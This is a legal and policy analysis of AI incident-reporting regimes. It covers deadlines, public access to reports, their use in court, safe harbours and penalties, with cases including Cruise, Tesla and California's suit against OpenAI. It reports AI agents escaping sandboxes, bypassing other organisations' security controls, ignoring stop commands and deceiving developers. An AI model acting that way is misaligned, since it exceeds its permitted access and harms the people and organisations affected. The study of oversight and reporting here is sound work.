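Suppose a hospital in Ghent uses an AI assistant that shows patients their records and recommends doses to doctors. A company in Dublin sells it as a medical device and built it on an American developer's general-purpose model, which has systemic risk. The company redesigned the assistant after 2 August 2028, so the AI Act covers it. Assume today's other laws still apply.

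The events of Monday 2 October 2028 are:

- **9 a.m.** Patients tell the hospital that its app is showing them other people's records.
- **10 a.m.** A child receives far too much morphine and stops breathing. Staff revive her.
- **11 a.m.** The hospital finds that the assistant calculated her dose from an adult's weight, and that 4,000 patients' records have leaked. It switches the assistant off.
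- **Noon.** The hospital phones the Dublin company.
- **4 p.m.** The company finds that an overnight update has mixed up patients at 40 hospitals, all in Belgium, and warns the other 39.

| Due | Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 October, 9 a.m. | Ghent hospital | NIS2 early warning | Belgian cybersecurity authority |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Ghent hospital | AI Act notice from a deployer | Belgian market surveillance authority |
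| Tuesday, noon | Dublin company | NIS2 early warning | Irish cybersecurity authority |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | Each of the other 39 hospitals | NIS2 early warning and AI Act notice | The same Belgian authorities |
| Wednesday 4 October | Dublin company | Device report, for a serious threat to public health | Belgian device authority |
| Thursday 5 October, 9 a.m. | Ghent hospital | GDPR breach report and second NIS2 report | Belgian data protection and cybersecurity authorities |
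| Thursday, noon | Dublin company | Second NIS2 report | Irish cybersecurity authority |
| Thursday, 4 p.m. | Each of the other 39 hospitals | GDPR breach report and second NIS2 report | The same Belgian authorities |
| Tuesday 17 October | Dublin company | AI Act report on the leak | Authority that Belgium has chosen for devices |
| Sunday 5 November | All 40 hospitals and the Dublin company | Final NIS2 reports, if they sent the second ones on 5 October | Cybersecurity authorities |
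| After the investigation | Dublin company | Final device report | Belgian device authority |

The Ghent hospital and the Dublin company must file 11 reports between them. The other hospitals must file five each, so one faulty update leads to 206 reports in total. The hospitals must also tell the affected patients about the leak without undue delay, and Belgian law may require them to report the overdose to the device authority.

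The Dublin company doesn't report the overdose under the AI Act because its product is a medical device. It does report the leak, since that is a large-scale breach of patients' data protection rights. The limit for medical devices is in Article 73, but the hospital's duty to report is in Article 26, so on a literal reading the hospital must include the overdose in its notice. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, but including the overdose adds only one sentence to the notice.

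The American developer hears about the events on Tuesday. If it reasonably suspects that its model led to the overdose, its report to the AI Office is due by Wednesday 18 October. On Friday the logs show that the model worked correctly but that the Dublin company's software had given it the wrong record, so the developer has nothing to report. If the logs had shown the model confusing two patients, the developer would have had to report the overdose.

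If the bill on reporting had already passed in the Council's form, the Ghent hospital could probably have filed its NIS2 and GDPR reports through one Belgian portal, and would probably have had until Friday morning instead of Thursday to file the GDPR report. It would apparently still have had to send the AI Act notice separately.

If the hospitals and the company had been American, the deadlines would have been much longer. It is uncertain whether the FDA regulates software that only advises doctors as a device. If it does, the company would have had until Tuesday 10 October to report to the FDA, because Columbus Day doesn't count as a work day. The first hospital would have had until 17 October to tell the company about the injury in writing, and until 1 December to report the leak under HIPAA. State breach laws might have required an earlier notice, and a listed company might have had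 to make a securities filing. The model's developer would not have had to report to California, because a wrong dose isn't a loss of control.

### What a short first deadline gains and costs

A short deadline helps most when the danger is still spreading. At 4 p.m. on that Monday, 39 other hospitals might have been giving wrong doses. The Dublin company could warn its own customers, but if it had been slow or hard to reach, an authority that had heard from Ghent could have warned them instead. The authority would have had to act on the notice that evening, which NHTSA failed to do with many of its old one-day reports.

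Short deadlines also make companies prepare. A company that may have to report within 24 hours needs someone on call who can decide to report, and that person is useful in an emergency even when no report is due. An early report also commits the company to an account of the facts before it knows which version would suit it best.

The main drawback of overlapping reporting duties is that the people who know enough to write the reports are also the ones trying to fix the problem. By Thursday morning the Ghent hospital has to send four reports while it treats a child and runs its wards without the assistant. DIGITALEUROPE complains that fragmented deadlines force companies to send updates too early. Early updates are a particular problem with AI, because it can take weeks to find out why a model did something. Companies afraid of missing a deadline will also report events that turn out to be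 trivial.

Much of this burden comes from what the first report must contain. The NIS2 early warning needs to state little more than whether the cause looks malicious and whether the incident could affect other countries, which a hospital can do in a few minutes. Financial firms under DORA must fill in a standard template with its own glossary of data fields. Cutting the first report to a few lines would be better than giving everyone another week to file it.

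A shorter deadline does little when nobody has noticed the incident, which was the main cause of delay in 2026, or when harm develops slowly and a few days make no difference.

By these tests, the AI Act's deadlines are in an odd order. A provider has two days to report discrimination across several countries but ten days to report a death, even if the system that caused it is still running elsewhere. Medical device law is more sensible because its two-day limit applies to any serious threat to public health, whether or not anyone has died.

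## Who may see a report and how it may be used

Once a company has filed a report, it has little control over where the report goes. The authority may publish it, pass it to another agency or use it when deciding on a fine, and an injured person's lawyer may ask for a copy. The laws mostly deal with these uses separately, so a report that journalists cannot obtain may still be used in court.

### Whether the public can obtain the report

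| Reports under | Can the public read an individual report? | What the authority withholds |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | The whole report |
| EU AI Act | Not routinely, though perhaps in part on request | Trade secrets, source code, and details that would harm investigations or security |
| NHTSA's crash order | Yes, online every month | Personal details and whatever the company claims is confidential |
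| FDA's device rule | Yes, in an online database | Patients' identities, trade secrets and the names of voluntary reporters |

The three states give reports the most protection. Under most public records laws, an agency removes the sensitive parts of a document and releases the rest, but the states' exemptions cover the entire report, including the developer's name. These exemptions allow an office to refuse a request but do not require it to. The access limits in California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover only reports related to internal use of a model, so the Office of Emergency Services could apparently choose to release any other incident report.

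Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including from reports on general-purpose models. Anyone may still ask the Commission for a report under the EU's 2001 rules on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if releasing the report would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. A request would therefore probably produce a heavily redacted document or nothing. Article 78 still allows authorities to warn the public about a danger.

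American crash data often lacks its most useful part, the narrative of the crash, because companies can have it blacked out. In 2025 Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo generally left its narratives readable. Without the narrative, a reader can learn that a car hit a fixed object at low speed, but not whether the software failed to detect it.

The FDA's database is the most open of the four. It names the manufacturer and the product and usually describes the event. Device makers have filed reports under these conditions for decades, which weakens the claim that companies can't report candidly if the public can read their reports. However, the openness may be one reason so many device reports contain so little information.

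### Passing the report to other authorities

California's Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but may then send it anyway. The section doesn't require them to tell the developer, remove sensitive details or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient, and any of these requirements would protect the developer better than the duty to consider risks.

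The list of recipients doesn't include other states, foreign regulators or other developers. If a company reports a weakness that its rivals' models probably share, the office has no express power to show the rivals the report, though it could presumably warn them in its own words.

New York's rule is broader than California's, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The new office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include other states, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may weigh the same risks as California's office but doesn't have to. It can also pass on developers' summaries of risk from internal use, which California's clause on sharing reports doesn't mention. In Illinois the attorney general receives every incident report from the start.

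In New York, a report stays exempt from the state's records law after the office shares it. But no state can exempt a copy held by a federal agency, because the federal Freedom of Information Act governs that copy. The Act protects confidential business information, though the agency may have to defend each redaction in court. Developers would do well to leave trade secrets out of their reports, which is easy because the states require so little information.

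### Whether a court or a prosecutor can use it

Suppose the worker whose arm was broken by the warehouse crane sues the developer of the AI agent that ran the crane. The records exemption stops his lawyer from getting the report from the state, but it covers only requests to public bodies, so the lawyer can demand a copy from the developer. California's reporting section doesn't keep reports out of evidence, and American courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it. New York's Act gives the worker no right to sue over a breach of the Act, but it leaves his other legal remedies intact.

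A statement that reporting is not an admission, like those in the FDA's device rule and from the European Commission, would help the developer only a little. It would stop the worker's lawyer from arguing that the developer conceded fault by filing, but the lawyer could still show the jury where the developer wrote that its agent had ignored several stop commands.

The state laws make this problem worse by requiring a developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For the crane, this explanation comes close to stating that the model went out of control and injured somebody. A careful developer would write only that it knows of facts supporting a reasonable belief that this happened, and would leave the cause open. New York's Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

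Some laws protect reports much more strongly. Under the federal device statute, nobody can use a hospital's report in a lawsuit between private parties unless the hospital knew it was false, but a manufacturer's report has no such protection. In Germany, the authority needs a company's consent to use its data breach notice in proceedings to fine that company. The 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps reports out of evidence, along with any drafts that a company wrote solely to prepare them, but leaves every other record open to the other side.

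That last rule protects the report but not the underlying facts. If it applied to the crane, the worker's lawyer could not quote the report but could still obtain the logs and question the engineers who read them. The worker would lose very little, as long as the logs still existed. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. A legislature that protects reports should therefore also require developers to preserve logs.

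Prosecutors can use reports too, and an American company, unlike a person, can't withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes guidance that the Justice Department issued on 3 December 2026. Under the guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. A report showing that a company noticed a dangerous fault in March and left the system running until June could help prove wilful blindness. A prompt report is more likely to help the company, because early detection, repair and self-reporting count under the guidance as strong evidence that its compliance programme works.

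### Privilege over the internal investigation

A company that expects a lawsuit often asks its lawyers to run the investigation. American law then usually protects from disclosure what employees tell the lawyers and what the lawyers write to prepare for the case. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that this protection covers communications but not the underlying facts. An engineer can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about the incident, but she must still answer the other side's questions about what she saw in the logs.

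Hiring a lawyer doesn't make every document privileged. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on the cause of a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. An AI developer that always investigates its incidents could face the same argument. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2010 that privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations, and the Commission may well take the same view under the AI Act.

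Michael Celone of MIT and colleagues argue that the fear of creating evidence also leads companies to produce too little formal analysis of their incidents, which leaves boards without information they need for oversight (Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). They propose that companies keep automatically generated factual records separate from investigations directed by lawyers, while still passing safety findings to engineers as requirements. A threshold in the system's monitoring data, fixed in advance, would determine when a matter goes to the lawyers.

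Fixing the threshold beforehand is the best part of this proposal, because it prevents a company from sending only its embarrassing cases to the lawyers. The analysis of causes is harder to handle, because it needs both the facts and a judgement about them. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root cause analysis in the final report, and most American courts hold that giving a privileged document to a regulator waives the privilege against everyone else. A company that has signed the Code should therefore write a separate technical analysis for the AI Office and assume that an American plaintiff may one day read it.

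Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### The yearly summaries

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Such reports are normally public. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

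The first report may contain almost nothing, because it can cover only events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and state officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not. The statute doesn't require a count of the reports that fell outside the definition, though that number would show legislators whether the definition is too narrow. New York's summaries start a year later and will include recommended changes to the Act, so its office could use them to raise the problem.

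With so few developers and incidents, it will be very hard to keep companies anonymous. If the summary for 2027 listed one loss of control with one injury, anyone who had read about the crane in the news would know which company was involved. The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, avoids publishing any count of patients between one and ten. If California adopted the same rule, it could not publish a count for any kind of incident that had happened between one and ten times.

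*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends leaving narrative text out of standardised reports and using categories broad enough that each contains enough cases, while acknowledging that this loses detail. With only a handful of cases a year, they might all have to go into a single category, "incident". Combining the three states' figures would add little, because developers will mostly report the same events to each state. Combining several years' figures would work better but would delay any lessons.

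Many of these incidents will already be public, since three of the four kinds involve an injury or serious harm. Anonymity matters most when a model has deceived its developer, because outsiders are unlikely to know about it. In those cases the office could describe the technique and the safeguard that failed, but omit the date, the model and the scale of the incident. Rivals would learn something useful, though they might still guess which company was involved.

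### Secrecy or disclosure

There are three main reasons to keep reports secret, and they apply to different parts of a report. Encouraging companies to be candid is a reason to protect their analysis of their own mistakes. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to withhold details of training and architecture, which a short report rarely needs. Security is the most persuasive reason at first, because an account of how somebody got around one model's safeguards may show others how to do the same to other models. But this reason no longer applies once developers have fixed the weakness, and none of the three state laws provides for releasing a report after that.

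The AI Incident Database argues for disclosure on the grounds that companies repeat one another's mistakes without a shared record of failures. Hoefer adds that such a record could help evaluators find behaviour to test, insurers work out which controls reduce risk, and courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Reports that a state emergency office keeps confidential don't help any of these groups.

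Disclosure also lets the public check the regulator. If California's office received an alarming report and did nothing, people outside the government might not find out, because the yearly summary must describe incidents but doesn't have to describe the office's response. Legislators receive the reports themselves only if the office or the attorney general chooses to send them.

A law can give different readers different versions of a report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, calls this "differential disclosure". The regulator might receive the full report, while other developers receive the technical cause and the public receives a short description with a date by which the authority must reconsider what it has withheld. This seems better than the states' blanket exemptions, although the authority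 would have to prepare each version.

### How a safe harbour would work

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), safe harbours usually give reduced penalties or immunity to companies that find violations through systematic checks, disclose them quickly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of this kind. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days, can avoid the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify. A similar policy for AI would reward developers for systematic checks, such as Anthropic's search of its old test logs in July 2026.

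Critics worry that a safe harbour would let companies escape responsibility by filing a report. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Khan criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework and treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. A company could also report early to secure immunity before anyone knew how bad the damage was.

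How serious these worries are depends on what the safe harbour covers. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which on a narrow reading covers only the consequences of having reported. Celone and colleagues want to shield companies from liability or enforcement "related to reporting safety incidents", wording that could also cover the incident itself. A good rule would keep the report out of evidence and reduce the fines for minor breaches, but leave an injured person's claim for compensation, such as the crane worker's, untouched. The pilots that GovAI recommends would show whether such a rule brings in reports of incidents that would otherwise go unreported.

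The Trump administration has moved towards broader protection for companies that report. In October its AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reports. In November it urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

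It is unclear whom the advice would protect. Newsroom America says it is for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, which would include Hugging Face. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as encouragement to go easy on AI companies whose models carry out the attacks, which would include OpenAI. Leniency is much easier to justify for the victim, which did not choose to run the agents. Either way, the advice is only a recommendation to federal agencies, so it can't stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing.

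Companies with good lawyers will probably want legal protection written into a statute. One existing statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, legally protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other and the government, but it expires in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

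## Penalties for late, incomplete or false reports

A company deciding whether to report an incident will also weigh the maximum penalty for not reporting and the chance that the authority finds out.

### The maximum penalties

| Law | Who enforces it | Missing or late report | False or incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | National authorities | Probably €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €7.5 million or 1%, for answers to a request |
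| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same, for answers to a request |
| California, frontier models | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million, for false statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York, frontier models | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |
| US, automated vehicles | NHTSA | About $27,900 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | The same, and prison in the worst cases |
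| US, medical devices | FDA | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation | The same, and possible prosecution |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace and other authorities | 10 million yuan in the most serious cases | The same |

In the EU the higher of the two amounts is the limit, except for small companies, which face the lower one.

The table includes the word "probably" because the AI Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine does not name Article 73. The list does name the deployer's duties, so a hospital that fails to tell the authority can clearly be fined. For providers, the list refers to a different article, which requires a quality management system with procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures has clearly breached that article. A provider that has good procedures but files late can argue that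 it has not, although member states can set their own penalties for other breaches of the Act. The smaller fine for misleading information covers only answers to an authority's request. If a provider's unprompted first report leaves out an embarrassing fact, the authority needs another ground to punish it.

For general-purpose models the Commission can fine any intentional or negligent breach of the relevant rules, which includes reporting late under Article 55.

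In California, New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers face penalties. New York's first version would have allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's limit does not grow with each day of delay, so a developer that has already missed the deadline has little more to lose by never reporting. A court can partly offset this by adjusting the amount to the severity of the violation. The federal vehicle statute deters delay better because its penalty grows with each day, as the FRONTIER Act's would.

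The vehicle statute also has the harshest criminal provision. Someone who misleads NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured people can go to prison for up to 15 years. Device law is more lenient on small lapses, since the FDA can seek a civil penalty for a missed report only if the lapse was significant or knowing, or created a risk to public health. But missed reports can also lead to criminal charges. In 2018 the Japanese company Olympus and one of its former executives pleaded guilty over missing reports on infections linked to its endoscopes, and the company agreed to pay $85 million.

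### How an authority learns that a report is missing

A late report gives itself away, because it contains the date of the incident. To discover a missing one, the authority needs another source.

Victims often reveal incidents. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Outside researchers revealed the RubyGems episode, and employees can use whistleblower channels. Sometimes one authority learns of an incident from another, as the California DMV did in the Cruise case.

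Audits and demands for data depend less on luck than these sources do. FDA inspectors read a manufacturer's complaint files and check whether it should have reported any of the complaints. NHTSA can inspect a carmaker's records, and the AI Office can demand documents from model providers. In Illinois, independent auditors will examine large developers from 2028, though they will check much more than incident reports.

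When California investigators demanded information from OpenAI, the company told them of more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of agents in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Failing to report the other 50 or so was not necessarily illegal, since California requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

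A demand for data is useless if the company kept no records, so European data protection law makes poor documentation an offence in itself. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €8 million for leaving information out of its report on a 2018 data breach and another €3 million for failing to document the breach properly. California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent rule.

### Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi business controlled by General Motors, was the first company to face penalties for hiding facts about an automated driving crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of both the report it had to send NHTSA within a day and the ten-day update.

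| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with a corrective plan and at least two years of extra reporting |
| 14 November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

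The NHTSA consent order concerns Cruise's reports about the crash rather than the crash. It also made Cruise report how many vehicles it was running and how far they travelled, which NHTSA has refused to require from the whole industry. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise keeps to the terms of the agreement for three years.

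The criminal case matters most to anyone drafting a report, because Cruise's offence was mainly an omission. A report can be a false record even if every sentence in it is true. It is less clear how far this applies to state AI reports, which need only "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but a developer that described a loss of control and left out the injury would be taking a similar risk.

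Cruise's dealings with the DMV were more disputed. The DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to play the video at meetings with regulators without describing what it showed, but that connection problems had interfered with some of the showings. A company can avoid this problem by stating the worst fact in writing.

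### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports after finding that many had been submitted several months or more after the crash. The rules at the time gave Tesla one or five days from receiving notice of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to establish the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports were still missing and whether the late ones were complete.

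No penalty seems to have followed so far, though at today's rate a single report filed 90 days late could cost $2.5 million. Tesla has a possible defence because the deadline runs from notice. If the fault kept crash data from reaching anyone at Tesla, the company could say that it had no notice until it repaired the fault. That argument would be hard to accept if the data had reached Tesla's servers and nobody had looked at it.

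NHTSA has severely punished systematic failures to report. In 2015 Honda agreed to pay two penalties of $35 million each, one for failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims over 11 years and the other for failing to report warranty claims and claims under customer satisfaction campaigns. The first penalty came to about $20,000 per unreported claim, far less than Cruise paid over one crash.

### The AI Office's first requests

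The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

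Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face break-in and Claude's entry into three organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office had judged these insufficient. It has not published its reasons, but its questions give some idea of what it wanted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). An account of one incident would not normally answer such questions about all of a company's testing.

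The AI Act's list of fines for general-purpose models does not cover incomplete documents that a company volunteers. But once the Office has made a formal request, the provider risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover for not answering or for giving a misleading or incomplete answer. Virkkunen had said that requests would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe.

The Commission must still show that the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product put into service. His reading fits the text better,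 and the Commission would have a stronger argument if it said that the escaped model shared its initial training with one already on sale.

The Commission was still questioning both companies in November. It has not found that either broke the Act, and it has fined nobody.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that on the same day OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations of its models' misbehaviour. The models had bypassed these organisations' security controls or disrupted their websites or services.

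California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without proper safeguards and misled the public about them. The complaint rests on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law contains a duty to report AI incidents. Bonta understandably does not present the case as one about a missed report, since state officials had already concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in.

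OpenAI's secrecy is still a large part of the case. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. The point about other labs has some merit, because Anthropic's models also entered outside systems, but it doesn't address the charge that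 OpenAI misled people.

Each of the two defendants faces a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the combined total would be about $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants.

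Other authorities are relying on general laws. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and in October the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the California statute that Bonta is using (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They may struggle to get the injunction they want, because private plaintiffs under that statute must show that they lost money or property.

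No one seems to have been penalized under SB 53 yet. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether the fines matter

OpenAI said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in under half an hour. For the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, that penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's 3 percent would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

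However, regulators rarely impose fines near these limits for bad reporting alone. The GDPR allows fines of up to 2 percent of turnover for it, but the Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late, and the Irish authority fined Twitter €450,000 for late notice and poor records. Meta's €8 million fine for an incomplete report was a tiny fraction of its revenue. The AI Office may well be just as restrained.

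A company also compares the fine with the cost of reporting. Reporting an incident may bring a lawsuit, an investigation and, in New York, a referral to the attorney general. If the company sees a one in ten chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, less than a few weeks of lawyers' time in a large case. On those numbers alone, it would stay silent. Being exposed for hiding an injury would harm the company far more than the fine, but the reporting laws don't control most of that harm. A penalty that grew with each day of silence and with the company's revenue would change the calculation more than a somewhat higher fixed limit.

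Cruise's experience suggests that losing permission to operate matters far more than fines. Its penalties totaled about $2.1 million. After the DMV suspended its permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's incomplete reporting made regulators trust the company much less, but it was not the only cause, since the DMV also considered the vehicles unsafe.

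No American authority has the same power over a frontier developer, because nobody needs a permit to train or release a model. The closest equivalent is in the EU, where national authorities can order a high-risk system off the market and the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Either step would be hard to justify for a late report alone, but easier if the provider had concealed a continuing danger. A court order like the one Bonta is seeking could also impose lasting supervision, as NHTSA's consent order did.

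Personal liability may worry executives more than any fine on the company. China's cybersecurity rules penalise the individuals responsible for late or false reports that cause serious harm, and American vehicle and device law allows prosecutions of individuals. SB 53 penalises only companies, but executives can still be sued under general law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That case does not concern incident reports, but a chief executive who knew of a reportable injury and told staff not to file could face a similar claim.

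## Whether reports come in and what regulators do with them

On 10 August 2026, seven months after SB 53's reporting duty took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, asked the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) whether it had received any reports under the law. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, didn't give a number. According to the hearing transcript on CalMatters, he said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold.

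Only the two older American regimes seem to have published counts.

| Regime | Reports received |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | None, because the duty hasn't started |
| EU, general-purpose models | No total published; OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face is known |
| California, frontier models | No number published |
| New York and Illinois, frontier models | None, because the duties start on 1 January 2027 |
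| China, AI content and cybersecurity | No figures on companies' reports about their own AI |
| US, automated vehicles | About 9,600 a year expected, including updates |
| US, medical devices with AI | At least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025 |

### What a low count can mean

A regulator that receives no reports can't tell from that alone whether the industry is safe, the reporting threshold is high, companies don't notice their own incidents, or companies notice them and keep quiet.

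California's reporting threshold is high enough to explain a count of zero reports. None of the best-known incidents of 2026 met the state's definition, so companies could have complied fully without reporting any of them. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions several apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, but an attempt that hurts nobody isn't reportable either.

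Developers may also fail to report because they misunderstand the law. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, described the threshold as 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, although one injury from a loss of control is enough. An engineer at a developer could make the same mistake. Cal OES sensibly briefed developers on their duties, but only after the summer's incidents.

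The best evidence on how the explanations combine comes from hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department examined events that had harmed Medicare patients. State rules required hospitals to report only about 12 of every 100 events, and hospitals reported about one. Most of the events they should have reported but didn't were also missing from their internal records. The inspector general concluded that hospitals had mostly failed to recognise the events rather than hidden them.

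Car makers have the same problem. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, it found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device. Air bags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that American police record.

A company can also notice a problem and not report it for years. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports linked to crumbling foam in its breathing machines. After Philips announced a recall in 2021, the FDA received more than 116,000 in under three years. Many of those reports were probably about illnesses that the foam didn't cause, so neither number measures the harm. Even companies that do file often file late. In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues found that manufacturers sent about 71 percent of 4.4 million device reports within the 30-day limit, but took more than six months after learning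 of the event to send about 9 percent.

A lack of reports about frontier models is equally hard to interpret. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that this didn't mean other developers had had none. By the August hearing, Snow was also listing Meta among the companies that had disclosed such failures.

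### The cost of reporting against the cost of silence

Suppose a large developer in California discovers a reportable incident. All the figures here are invented, but the method would work with real ones.

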